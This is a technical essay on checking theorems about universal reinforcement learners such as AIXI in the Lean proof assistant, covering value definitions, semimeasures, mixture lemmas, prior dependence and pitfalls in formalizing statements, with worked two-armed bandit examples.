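# Machine-checking optimality results for universal reinforcement learners: prior dependence, Pareto optimality and asymptotic optimality

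## Universal agents and machine-checked proof: the background

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error. The agent acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Most of the field assumes that the environment is simple in some way, for example that the next observation depends only on the last one. Universal reinforcement learners are mathematical idealizations that make no such assumptions and have unlimited computing power. They give some weight to every environment that a computer program could simulate, and choose the actions that do best on the weighted average across those environments. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is of theoretical interest as a candidate definition of what a perfectly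 general learner would do.

Researchers have proved many theorems about how well such agents perform, many of them discouraging. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI can misbehave drastically if its initial weights are badly chosen. Leike (2016) extended those results and added some positive ones in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, his doctoral thesis under Hutter. The proofs are short and written for human readers, who fill in small gaps without noticing them. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. Anyone checking these theorems with one has to start with the definitions.

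### The interaction loop

Time runs in steps $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ At each step the agent takes an action $a_t$ from a finite set and receives a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history $h$ is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ of each next action $a$ after history $h$. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e \mid ha)$ of each next percept $e$ after history $h$ and action $a$. The probability of a history under $\pi$ and $\nu$ is the product of the probabilities that $\pi$ gives to each of its actions and $\nu$ gives to each of its percepts.

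A two-armed bandit is about the smallest example in which an agent has something to learn. It is a slot machine with two levers, left and right. The agent receives no observations, only a reward of 0 or 1 after each pull. The left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The right lever does so with probability 0.8 in environment $\nu_1$ and 0.2 in environment $\nu_2$. The agent does not know which of the two environments it is in.

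### Discounting and value

An infinite sum of rewards may diverge, so the theory attaches a weight to each step. A discount function $\gamma$ assigns a weight $\gamma_t \ge 0$ to step $t$, and the weights have a finite sum. The tail sum

$$\Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k$$

is the weight that remains from step $t$ on. For the bandit, take $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$. Then $\Gamma_t = 2^{1-t}$, and at every step exactly half of the remaining weight sits on the next reward.

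The effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest $k$ for which $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon$. This is how far ahead the agent must look to cover all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. Leike proves that ignoring everything beyond this horizon changes a value by at most $\varepsilon$. In the bandit, three steps cover all but an eighth of the weight and seven steps cover all but a hundredth, at any time step. With $\gamma_t = t^{-2}$, however, the horizon for an eighth is roughly $7t$, so an agent at step 1,000 has to look about 7,000 steps ahead. Several theorems about learning in the limit require the horizon to stay bounded, which it does not for this $\gamma$.

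The value of a policy in an environment is the expected discounted reward from now on, divided by the remaining weight:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+2} r_{t+2} + \cdots}{\Gamma_t} \;\middle|\; h\right],$$

where $t$ is the step that follows the history $h$, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything that can happen when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$ from there.

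The division keeps the value between 0 and 1. The Bellman equation expresses the value recursively, as a weighted sum of the next reward and the value of what comes after it, with weights $\gamma_t/\Gamma_t$ and $\Gamma_{t+1}/\Gamma_t$. In the bandit both weights are one half, which makes hand calculation easy.

Always pulling right in $\nu_1$ has value 0.8, since every step pays 0.8 on average. Consider a policy that pulls right once, then keeps pulling right if the first pull paid and otherwise switches permanently to the left lever. In $\nu_1$ the first pull contributes $\tfrac12 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. The agent then stays right with probability 0.8 (future value 0.8) or switches left with probability 0.2 (future value 0.5), which contributes $\tfrac12(0.64 + 0.10) = 0.37$. The total is 0.77. The same calculation for $\nu_2$ gives 0.32.

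The optimal value $V_\nu^*(h)$ is the least upper bound of $V_\nu^\pi(h)$ over all policies, and a policy is optimal in $\nu$ if it attains that value after every history. An optimal policy exists under the assumptions above (finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards, a summable discount).

### Mixtures, posteriors and AIXI

An agent that does not know its environment can start from a prior, a positive weight $w(\nu)$ for each candidate. The mixture $\xi$ is the weighted sum of the candidates, and it is itself an environment. As percepts arrive, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

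$$w(\nu \mid h) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)},$$

where $\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ gives to the percepts in $h$, given the actions in $h$. Suppose the bandit player starts with weight 0.5 on each environment, pulls right and wins. The posterior weight of $\nu_1$ is $0.5 \times 0.8 / (0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2) = 0.8$. A loss on the next right pull would bring it back to exactly 0.5. Pulls of the left lever never move it, because that lever behaves identically in both environments.

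The value of a policy in the mixture is the posterior-weighted average of its values in the candidate environments. After that one win, always going right has value $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ in the mixture, compared with 0.5 for going left. The table gives starting values for four policies, first in each environment and then in the mixture under two priors.

| Policy | In $\nu_1$ | In $\nu_2$ | Mixture, $w(\nu_1)=0.5$ | Mixture, $w(\nu_1)=0.1$ |
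|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always right | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Right once, then right after a win, left after a loss | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.545 | 0.365 |
| Right once, then left after a win, right after a loss | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.455 | 0.275 |

Under the even prior, experimenting is worthwhile. The best policy, which is not in the table, pulls right until its losses outnumber its wins and then pulls left forever. Its value is about 0.547. Under the prior that gives $\nu_1$ a probability of only 0.1, the best policy never pulls the right lever. Even if a single right pull revealed the environment, starting with it would be worth only $\tfrac12 \times 0.26 + \tfrac12(0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.5) = 0.395$, which is less than the 0.5 from pulling left.

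AIXI follows the same recipe with a far larger list of candidates. Leike and Hutter use the class of all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. This class includes every computable environment and also some "semimeasures", in which percepts may stop coming. The class is countable, so a prior can give every member a positive weight with a total of at most 1. A standard choice is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\nu$ on some chosen universal computer. The weighted sum is then a universal mixture, and AIXI is any policy that is optimal in it. More than one policy can qualify, because two actions can tie and the definition does not break the tie. The weights also depend on the chosen computer, because an environment with a short program on one machine may need a long program on another.

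Shane Legg and Hutter proposed scoring a policy's general intelligence by its value in a universal mixture at the start of interaction. The last two columns of the table give a small-scale version of that score.

### Why "optimal" needs a definition

If the environment is known, the best policy is the one with the highest value, and finding it is a matter of calculation. If the environment is unknown, no policy can be guaranteed to meet that standard. In the bandit, the best first move is right in $\nu_1$ and left in $\nu_2$, and an agent that has seen nothing yet cannot tell which environment it is in, so no policy is optimal in both. Calling a learner optimal therefore requires specifying how to compare policies across environments. Leike lists eight candidate definitions of optimality. The ones that matter most here fall into three families: a policy may be best under one prior, undominated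 across environments (no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere), or optimal in the limit, so that its value approaches the optimal value as time passes.

The bandit example shows that these notions of optimality differ. The agent whose prior gives $\nu_1$ a weight of 0.1 always pulls left, which by construction is best under its prior. It is also undominated, since every policy that ever tries the right lever does worse in $\nu_2$. But if the true environment is $\nu_1$, the agent collects 0.5 per step forever when it could have collected 0.8, so it is not optimal in the limit.

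In this small class, requiring a policy to be undominated excludes the last policy in the table, which does worse than the one above it in both environments. According to Leike, the criterion excludes nothing once the class contains every computable environment. He concludes that, of his eight notions of optimality, only optimality in the limit is both achievable and independent of a choice of prior, though even agents that achieve it have some undesirable properties.

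### What a proof assistant checks

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, using a program such as Isabelle, HOL Light, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular of these among mathematicians and has a large community library called Mathlib.

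A Lean file holds definitions, statements and proofs. A statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type, roughly as 3 is a term of the type "natural number". A small program called the kernel checks that the term has the type. People rarely write these terms by hand. They use commands called tactics, which search for a term and pass it to the kernel, so a bug in a tactic cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted. Isabelle and its relatives protect their kernels by making "theorem" a protected data type. Only the functions that implement the rules of inference can produce a value of that type, so the system doesn't need to store the proof afterwards. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) prefers this approach.

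The reliability of a checked proof then depends on the kernel, and kernels have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which Lean's kernel accepted. The proof was invalid and exploited a missing check in the kernel, as de Moura explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it because the week-old version in use had an unrelated bug. Paulson took this as evidence against keeping proof terms for rechecking, and wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through. De Moura's account, from two days later, gives some evidence to the contrary. An AI system built for cybersecurity work had since found several more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

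By October Lean shipped with four additional kernels. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), one of them has a machine-checked proof of consistency (which assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent), and a single command rechecks a project with all of them. This leaves little to worry about for theorems about AIXI. The July bug could be triggered only by sending specially built declarations straight to the kernel, which a person writing an ordinary proof does not do by accident.

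Lean also lets an author use the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing proof, or declare new axioms, so a theorem it accepts may still lack a full proof. Lean's reference manual recommends printing the list of axioms that a theorem depends on. Three standard axioms are harmless, but a `sorry` anywhere in the chain appears in the list as an additional axiom.

### Whether the statement is the right one

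All of that concerns whether the proof establishes the formal statement. Whether the statement has its intended meaning is a separate question that no kernel can answer. Pollack (1997) made this distinction in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) makes the same distinction in a closely related setting, noting that a machine can check a proof automatically, but only human experts can judge whether a formalized statement is correct.

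Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers $a, b, c, n$ with $n \ge 3$, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$. Lean compiles it, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. This mistake would surface when nobody could prove the statement, but a mistake that left the statement true and only weakened it would not surface this way, because someone could still prove it.

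Here is how optimality might look in Lean, given earlier definitions of policies, environments, histories and value:

```lean
def OptimalIn (π : Policy) (ν : Environment) : Prop :=
  ∀ h : History, value ν π h = ⨆ π' : Policy, value ν π' h

theorem alwaysLeft_optimal : OptimalIn alwaysLeft nu2 := by
  sorry
```

The first part defines a policy π to be optimal in an environment ν when, for every history h, the value of π in ν after h equals the least upper bound of the values of all policies in ν after h. The second part states a true theorem, with the proof to follow, that the policy that always pulls left is optimal in $\nu_2$.

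Even two lines leave room for error. "For every history" includes histories that π itself would never produce. Suppose π starts by going left and keeps going left, but goes right forever if the history contains a right pull. In $\nu_2$ this policy earns the same reward as always going left, but it fails the definition because its value after a right pull is 0.2 rather than 0.5. It would pass if the formalizer replaced "for every history" with "for the empty history". Both versions compile, but only the first is faithful to Leike and Hutter's paper, whose definition requires all histories.

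The symbol ⨆, which denotes a least upper bound, can also cause an unnoticed error. Lean's functions must return something on every input, and Mathlib assigns 0 to the least upper bound of a set of real numbers that is unbounded above. Degenne (2025), in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, calls this kind of default value a standard trick that avoids carrying hypotheses through every expression. The default does no harm when rewards lie between 0 and 1. But if the formalizer forgot to bound the rewards, a policy with value exactly 0 could count as optimal in an environment where the values of other policies have no upper bound.

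The word `Environment` needs a definition too. The closest object in Mathlib is what Degenne calls a Markov kernel (unrelated to the kernel that checks proofs), a function that assigns to each input a probability distribution over outputs. In his example, tomorrow's weather is good with probability 0.8 after a good day and 0.4 after a bad one. An environment has the same form, with a history and an action as input and a percept as output.

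Sometimes the source does not settle what the statement should be. Leike and Hutter say that an agent has a finite lifetime $m$ when $\Gamma_{m+1} = 0$, so step $m$ still counts. The text of Leike's thesis uses $\Gamma_m = 0$ instead, so step $m$ does not count, but the thesis's table of discount functions gives $\Gamma_m = 1/m$ for the finite-horizon case, which matches the earlier paper. A human reader adjusts without thinking, but a formalizer has to choose one convention, and the choice shifts a theorem about "the first $m$ steps" by one step.

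Checking formal statements matters more now that machines write so many proofs. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. People still have to read the statements, and they do not always do so. By the Xena blog's count, about 38 of some 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had not claimed that it did). The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which AI has also formalized, rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

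Even when a theorem is stated correctly and its formal proof is correct, the printed proof remains unchecked if the formal proof takes a different route. For example, OpenAI produced a written proof and a Lean proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up, and *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the two do not correspond. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any fixed level of uncomputable problem, so no translator can be guaranteed to be faithful on every text. A careful person can still compare a short proof with its formal version line by line, and the proofs in Leike and Hutter's paper are short enough for that.

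## What "value" means when an environment can stop

A program that simulates an environment can fall into an endless loop before it prints the next percept. The percepts then stop, and the probabilities that the program assigns to the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. With $\nu(h)$ again standing for the probability of the percepts in $h$, an environment is a semimeasure if

$$\nu(h) \;\ge\; \sum_{e} \nu(hae)$$

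for every history $h$ and action $a$. If equality always holds and the empty history has probability 1, the environment is a probability measure, and the percepts never stop.

The universal mixture includes programs that can stop because an algorithm can list all programs, but no algorithm can determine which of them define probability measures, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. For every history, there is a program that prints exactly those percepts and then stops. This program has positive weight, so the mixture loses some probability at every step. A common repair, Solomonoff normalization, rescales the remaining probability at each step so that it adds up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the lost probability, let alone one that keeps the mixture lower semicomputable (able to be approximated from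 below by a program).

### Two ways to count the rewards

If percepts can stop, "expected discounted reward" has two readings. The recursive value counts every reward that arrives, whether or not the environment stops later:

$$V^{\mathrm{rec}}(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\,\sum_{h'} \gamma_k r_k\,\frac{\nu(h')}{\nu(h)},$$

where $h'$ runs over the continuations of $h$ up to step $k$ in which the policy chooses the actions. The iterative value adds up whole reward sequences and then lets their length grow:

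$$V^{\mathrm{it}}(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{h'} \bigl(\gamma_t r_t + \dots + \gamma_m r_m\bigr)\frac{\nu(h')}{\nu(h)},$$

where $h'$ now runs over continuations up to step $m$. A history that stops early drops out of this sum and takes all its rewards with it.

In one example environment, rewards at the first two steps have weights $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = \tfrac12$, and later rewards have weight zero. At the first step, the agent receives a reward of 1 whatever it does. At the second, it can play safe and receive 0.4, or gamble. If it gambles, the environment stops with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives a reward of 1. If the environment gets past the second step, it continues forever.

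| Second action | Recursive value at the start | Iterative value at the start | Either value after the first reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$ | $\tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.5$ | 0.5 |
| Safe | $0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$ | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The recursive value is higher for the gamble at both times. At the start, the iterative value is higher for playing safe, because stopping would wipe out the first reward too. Once the agent has that reward, the iterative value no longer includes it and is higher for the gamble.

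Because of this reversal, this environment has no optimal policy under the iterative definition. An optimal policy must attain the optimal value after every history, so it would have to play safe at the second step to attain 0.7 at the start, and also gamble at that step to attain 0.5 after the first reward. The same thing happens with $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, so the short lifetime is not the cause.

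Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, define value iteratively, define optimality over all histories, and cite an earlier theorem for the claim that every environment in the class has an optimal policy. Under these definitions the claim is false, so anyone who entered them into Lean as printed would be unable to prove it. This barely affects the paper's upper bounds, because they concern the policy that takes the action with the highest optimal value after each history, and that policy still exists.

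Leike and Hutter recognize that the iterative value can favor bad actions. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward $\varepsilon$ and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The iterative value of the first action is 0, so the agent chooses the second. They describe the iterative value as conditioning on surviving forever. They keep it in the paper because Hutter's 2005 book defined infinite-horizon AIXI that way, as a natural adaptation of minimax search in games. In an environment that never ends, the two definitions agree. Leike and Hutter decline to debate whether environments really end, and prefer the recursive value because it makes AIXI easier to approximate.

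### How far AIXI is from computable

Leike and Hutter measure this with the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how uncomputable they are. At level $\Delta_1$, a program gives the answer. At level $\Delta_2$, called "limit computable", a program produces guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but nothing signals when they have settled. Each higher level needs an oracle that answers halting questions about the level below. The table gives their upper bounds for discounted agents with an infinite horizon.

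| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, iterative value | $\Delta_4$ | $\Delta_3$ |
| AIXI, recursive value | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |
| Optimal agent for a known environment that never stops | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ |

The recursive value is easier to compute because rewards are never negative. Looking one step further ahead can only add to the sum, so every partial sum (before division by $\nu(h)$) is a valid lower bound. The iterative sum can fall as more probability disappears. Exact optimality adds a level of difficulty because the agent has to recognize ties, and confirming that two real numbers are equal is harder than finding the larger of two that differ. For the iterative value, even the approximately optimal agent is $\Pi_2$-hard for some universal machines, so it is not limit computable. The known lower bounds for the recursive agent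 are weaker and leave its exact level open.

No version of AIXI is computable, whichever universal machine defines it. If one were, a computable environment could run a copy of it, give a reward of 0 as long as the agent's actions match the copy's, and give a reward of 1 forever after the first mismatch. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, so in this environment the value it expects falls towards 0. The environment is deterministic, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight $w$, and deviating always has value at least $w$ in the mixture. Once the expected value of following AIXI's policy drops below $w$, that policy is no longer optimal in the mixture, which contradicts AIXI's definition.

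None of this stops a proof assistant from checking theorems about AIXI. Lean can reason about functions that no program computes.

### Missing probability as ignorance

The recursive value treats a stopped environment as one that gives zero reward from then on. Martin, Everitt and Hutter earlier made this precise by interpreting the lost probability as the chance of death, meaning entry into a permanent state of zero reward. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the lost probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops producing output may have nothing further to predict. On this reading, a semimeasure is an incomplete description, compatible with every probability measure that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does.

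To compute expectations from such a description, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral. For a quantity $f \ge 0$ that depends on the whole history, it is

$$\oint f\,d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(f \ge b)\,db.$$

For a probability measure, this integral is the ordinary expectation. For the semimeasures here and bounded $f$, it is a worst-case value, the lowest expectation among all compatible probability measures. In the two-step example, the agent that gambles always gets a discounted total of at least 0.5, but the guaranteed probability of a total of 1 is only 1/2. The integral is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times \tfrac12 = 0.75$, which matches the recursive value.

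Wyeth and Hutter prove that the recursive and Choquet values agree whenever rewards come from a finite set of nonnegative numbers that includes 0. The worst way to continue a stopped history is then to give a reward of 0 forever, which adds exactly as much value as stopping does. Their "perilous" environment shows why the 0 matters. At each step the agent chooses a reward of 1 or 2, and choosing 2 ends the interaction with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. With $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, always choosing 1 has value 1 under both definitions, and always choosing 2 has recursive value 2/3. The worst continuation of a stopped history now gives a reward of 1 forever, so the Choquet value $v$ of always choosing 2 satisfies $v = \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12(1 + \tfrac12 v)$. This gives $v = 4/3$, so the two definitions rank the policies in opposite orders.

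Subtracting 1 from every reward in that environment changes the recursive values to 0 for the cautious policy and 1/3 for the reckless one, which reverses their recursive ranking. In an environment that never stops, adding a constant to all rewards changes no preference, and scaling rewards into the range from 0 to 1 is harmless. In a semimeasure, the scaling partly determines how bad it is to stop. The usual assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1 does not guarantee that 0 is a possible reward, so a formal version of the Choquet theorem needs that as an additional hypothesis.

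Wyeth and Hutter extend the construction from reward sums to other utility functions. The Choquet value stays lower semicomputable when the utility is nonnegative and both it and the environment are lower semicomputable. Under the death reading, negative rewards can make the value no longer lower semicomputable. They call the work exploratory and concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. The recursive value is the one to use for checking the older theorems, so $V$ refers to it from here on.

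### The value in a mixture

Nearly every argument about AIXI uses the posterior-weighted averaging that gave the bandit's mixture values. For two components, with $\nu = q\rho + q'\rho'$, the lemma behind it states that

$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = q\,\frac{\rho(h)}{\nu(h)}\,V_\rho^\pi(h) + q'\,\frac{\rho'(h)}{\nu(h)}\,V_{\rho'}^\pi(h).$$

Leike and Hutter prove the lemma in an appendix to their paper on bad priors. They expand the value by one step with the Bellman equation, assume that the lemma holds one step later, and collect terms. They call this "induction from infinity" and justify it by noting that $\Gamma_t$ tends to 0. No proof assistant has such a rule. Ordinary induction starts from a base case, but here each step assumes the lemma for a longer history.

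The idea behind it is sound, and an ordinary proof is short. Let $D(h)$ be the difference between the two sides after multiplying through by $\nu(h)$:

$$D(h) = \nu(h)V_\nu^\pi(h) - q\rho(h)V_\rho^\pi(h) - q'\rho'(h)V_{\rho'}^\pi(h).$$

When the Bellman equation expands all three values, the immediate rewards cancel and leave

$$\Gamma_t D(h) = \Gamma_{t+1} \sum_e D(hae),$$

where $a$ is the policy's action after $h$. Both parts of $D(h')$ lie between 0 and $\nu(h')$, so $|D(h')| \le \nu(h')$ for every $h'$. Applying the equation $n$ times therefore gives $\Gamma_t |D(h)| \le \Gamma_{t+n}\,\nu(h)$. The right-hand side tends to 0 as $n$ grows, so $D(h) = 0$ whenever $\Gamma_t > 0$.

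The definition of value in the same paper has a similar flaw. It defines the value after $h$ in terms of values after longer histories, and the recursion never reaches a base case, so Lean would reject it. The equation is true, but it can have more than one solution. In an environment that never stops, adding $c/\Gamma_t$ to every value gives another solution for any nonzero constant $c$. Requiring values to lie between 0 and 1 leaves only the intended solution. It is safer to define the value by the infinite sum given earlier and prove the Bellman equation from it.

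Histories of probability zero also need attention, because the lemma divides by $\nu(h)$. For the universal mixture, $\nu(h)$ is never zero, because for every finite sequence of percepts, some environment in the class produces it. A component can still have $\rho(h) = 0$, which leaves its value after $h$ undefined. A human reader ignores the term because its weight is 0, but the printed proof divides by $\rho(h)$, so a formal version of it would need a separate case. The multiplied version avoids the problem, because 0 times any finite default value is 0.

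Leike gives a different proof in his thesis and notes that Hutter's book had stated the lemma without proof and for the iterative value. He splits the conditional probability of future events into two weighted parts and uses the linearity of expectation. This proof is shorter, but it divides by the probability of $h$ under the environment and the policy together. That probability is 0 whenever $h$ contains an action that the policy would not take, although the lemma is stated for all histories.

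The thesis and *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) also define value as a conditional expectation, which has the same weakness. Under the bandit policy that always pulls left, any history containing a right pull has probability 0, so a literal conditional expectation is undefined there. If a formalizer lets it default to 0, always pulling left has value 0 after such a history, while other policies reach 0.5. The theorem that always pulling left is optimal in $\nu_2$ then becomes false. The infinite sum doesn't have this problem, since it starts from $h$ and uses the policy only for later actions.

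AIXI's mixture has infinitely many components, so the two-component lemma must be extended before it applies. Leike treats this extension as immediate, but repeating the lemma only covers finite mixtures. The same argument with $D(h)$ works for a countable mixture, but it requires exchanging two infinite sums. A standard theorem allows this because all the terms are nonnegative.

### Moving a theorem between the two settings

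The paper on bad priors and the paper on Thompson sampling share some authors and most of their notation, but they make different assumptions.

| | Leike and Hutter, bad priors | Leike and colleagues, Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | One action per history | A probability distribution over actions |
| Environments | May stop; lower semicomputable | Never stop; need not be computable |
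| Class | All lower semicomputable environments | Any countable class that contains the true environment |
| Prior weights | Sum to at most 1 | Sum to exactly 1 |
| Value | Recursion over the next percept | Conditional expectation over infinite histories |

The difference matters in the Thompson sampling paper. Its main theorem, that the agent's value converges to the optimal value in mean, is about environments that never stop. In the discussion, Leike and colleagues apply Thompson sampling to the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures to show that it can achieve a nearly maximal Legg–Hutter score. But one step of the theorem's proof relies on next-percept probabilities adding up to exactly 1, so the proof as written does not cover that class.

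A standard construction closes the gap by adding a new percept, "stopped", which carries reward 0 and repeats forever, and giving it all the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter prove the underlying fact that a semimeasure with total probability 1 corresponds to exactly one probability measure over finite and infinite sequences together. A formalizer would then have to show that every policy's value in the completed environment equals its recursive value in the original, and that completing a mixture gives the same result as mixing the completed components. Both follow from the definitions. If the prior weights sum to less than 1, the remainder can be assigned to an environment that stops at once without changing the mixture on any nonempty history. The completed environments are generally no longer lower semicomputable, but this doesn't affect the Thompson sampling theorem, which requires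 only a countable class.

Results from the paper on bad priors face other obstacles. Randomizing cannot raise the optimal value, because the average value of several actions never exceeds the value of the best one. Once this is proved, a theorem about which action is optimal carries over to stochastic policies. A theorem about every policy, such as the one that every policy is Pareto optimal, does not carry over automatically, because it must also cover stochastic policies and competitors that the original proof did not consider. The "dogmatic" prior, which locks AIXI into a chosen policy, also depends on the choice of class. It uses an altered version of the universal mixture as another environment in the class, and an arbitrary countable class may not contain such an environment.

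### Optimal policies, ties and used-up discounts

For the recursive value, an optimal policy exists in every environment of the class. There are finitely many actions, so after each history at least one has the highest optimal value, and the policy can take it. Its shortfall from the optimal value is then $\Gamma_{t+1}/\Gamma_t$ times its average shortfall one step later. Repeating this $n$ times bounds the shortfall by $\Gamma_{t+n}/\Gamma_t$, which tends to 0 as $n$ grows, so the shortfall is 0. The argument uses the Bellman equation for optimal values, and it would fail at that step for the iterative value.

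Without discounting, an optimal policy may not exist. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the agent receives $1 - 1/t$ if it first presses a button at step $t$, and nothing otherwise. Pressing one step later always gives more, but never pressing gives nothing, so no policy is optimal. For general utility functions, they assume continuity, which roughly means that the distant future matters less and less, and use a compactness argument to prove that an optimal policy exists.

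In the computability paper, Leike and Hutter break ties by fixing an order on the actions. Without such a rule, "AIXI" refers to a set of policies. Anyone formalizing a theorem about AIXI then has to specify whether it holds for all of them or only for some, and one version can be harder to prove than the other. Allowing stochastic policies enlarges the set, because a policy that randomizes among tied actions is also optimal.

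The total remaining discount $\Gamma_t$ can also reach 0, as it does at step 3 of the two-step example. From then on, the formula for value divides 0 by 0. Leike's thesis and his three papers with Hutter set the value to 0 in that case, which makes every policy optimal. They give no convention for the effective horizon, the smallest $k$ for which $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t$ is at most $\varepsilon$. In Lean, dividing by 0 gives 0, so the horizon would be 0 steps when $\Gamma_t = 0$. Thompson sampling draws an environment, follows its optimal policy for one effective horizon and draws again, so with a horizon of 0 steps it would draw environments forever without acting. Assuming $\Gamma_t > 0$ for every $t$ and $\varepsilon < 1$ avoids this. The second assumption is needed because $k = 0$ already qualifies when $\varepsilon \geq 1$.

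The two definitions of the horizon differ slightly even when nothing runs out. Leike's thesis requires the ratio to be at most $\varepsilon$, while the Thompson sampling paper requires it to be less than $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$ and $\varepsilon = 1/8$, the thesis's definition gives 3 steps and the paper's gives 4, but the paper's formula for geometric discounting, $\lceil \log_\gamma \varepsilon \rceil$, gives 3.

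## How the choice of prior can fix an agent's behaviour and its intelligence score

The weights in a universal mixture depend on the universal computer used to measure program length. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) nevertheless described AIXI as essentially uniquely defined, in contrast to Bayesian statistics, which leaves the prior open. In 2015, Leike and Hutter constructed a prior that makes every policy optimal, and others that make AIXI follow almost any chosen policy. The choice of prior cannot cause problems this severe in a system that only predicts.

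### What a change of machine costs a predictor

Solomonoff induction is the passive counterpart of AIXI. It predicts the next symbol of a sequence from a universal mixture of programs that print sequences, and it never acts. Let $M_U(x)$ be the probability that it gives to a sequence starting with $x$ when the programs run on the universal machine $U$. Any universal machine can imitate any other machine after reading a suitable prefix, which works like a compiler. If the prefix that makes $U$ imitate $V$ has $c$ bits, then

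$$M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c}\, M_V(x),$$

a constant that *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) gives explicitly. The same inequality holds in the other direction with another compiler.

Log loss, a common measure of prediction error, adds $-\log_2 p$ whenever something happens to which the predictor gave probability $p$. Taking logarithms turns the factor $2^{-c}$ into an added term, so $U$'s total loss over the sequence exceeds $V$'s by at most $c$ bits. With a five-bit compiler, the excess over a million symbols averages at most 0.000005 bits per symbol. This is why theorists in the field treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for all machines, a practice that *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes.

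Lower semicomputable universal mixtures of environments bound each other in the same way. Suppose that $\xi'(h) \ge a\,\xi(h)$ and $\xi(h) \ge b\,\xi'(h)$ for every history $h$, with positive constants $a$ and $b$. Rewards are nonnegative, so the same factors bound the values of policies at the start. If $\pi'$ is optimal in $\xi'$ and $\pi^*$ is optimal in $\xi$, then

$$V_\xi^{\pi'} \;\ge\; b\,V_{\xi'}^{\pi'} \;\ge\; b\,V_{\xi'}^{\pi^*} \;\ge\; ab\,V_\xi^{\pi^*}.$$

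An agent with the "wrong" prior therefore keeps at least a fraction $ab$ of the best value. This is a kind of invariance theorem, but it guarantees very little. With $a = 0.025$ and $b = 2^{-20}$, the fraction is about $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$. A fixed excess in log loss eventually becomes negligible because log loss can grow forever, but value never exceeds 1, so a small constant factor can mean losing nearly all of it.

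A predictor can correct a bad prior because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never correct a prior that is wrong about the other actions. Leike and Hutter's two constructions are extreme examples of this problem, and Leike concludes in his thesis that AIXI can have no invariance theorem like the ones for prediction.

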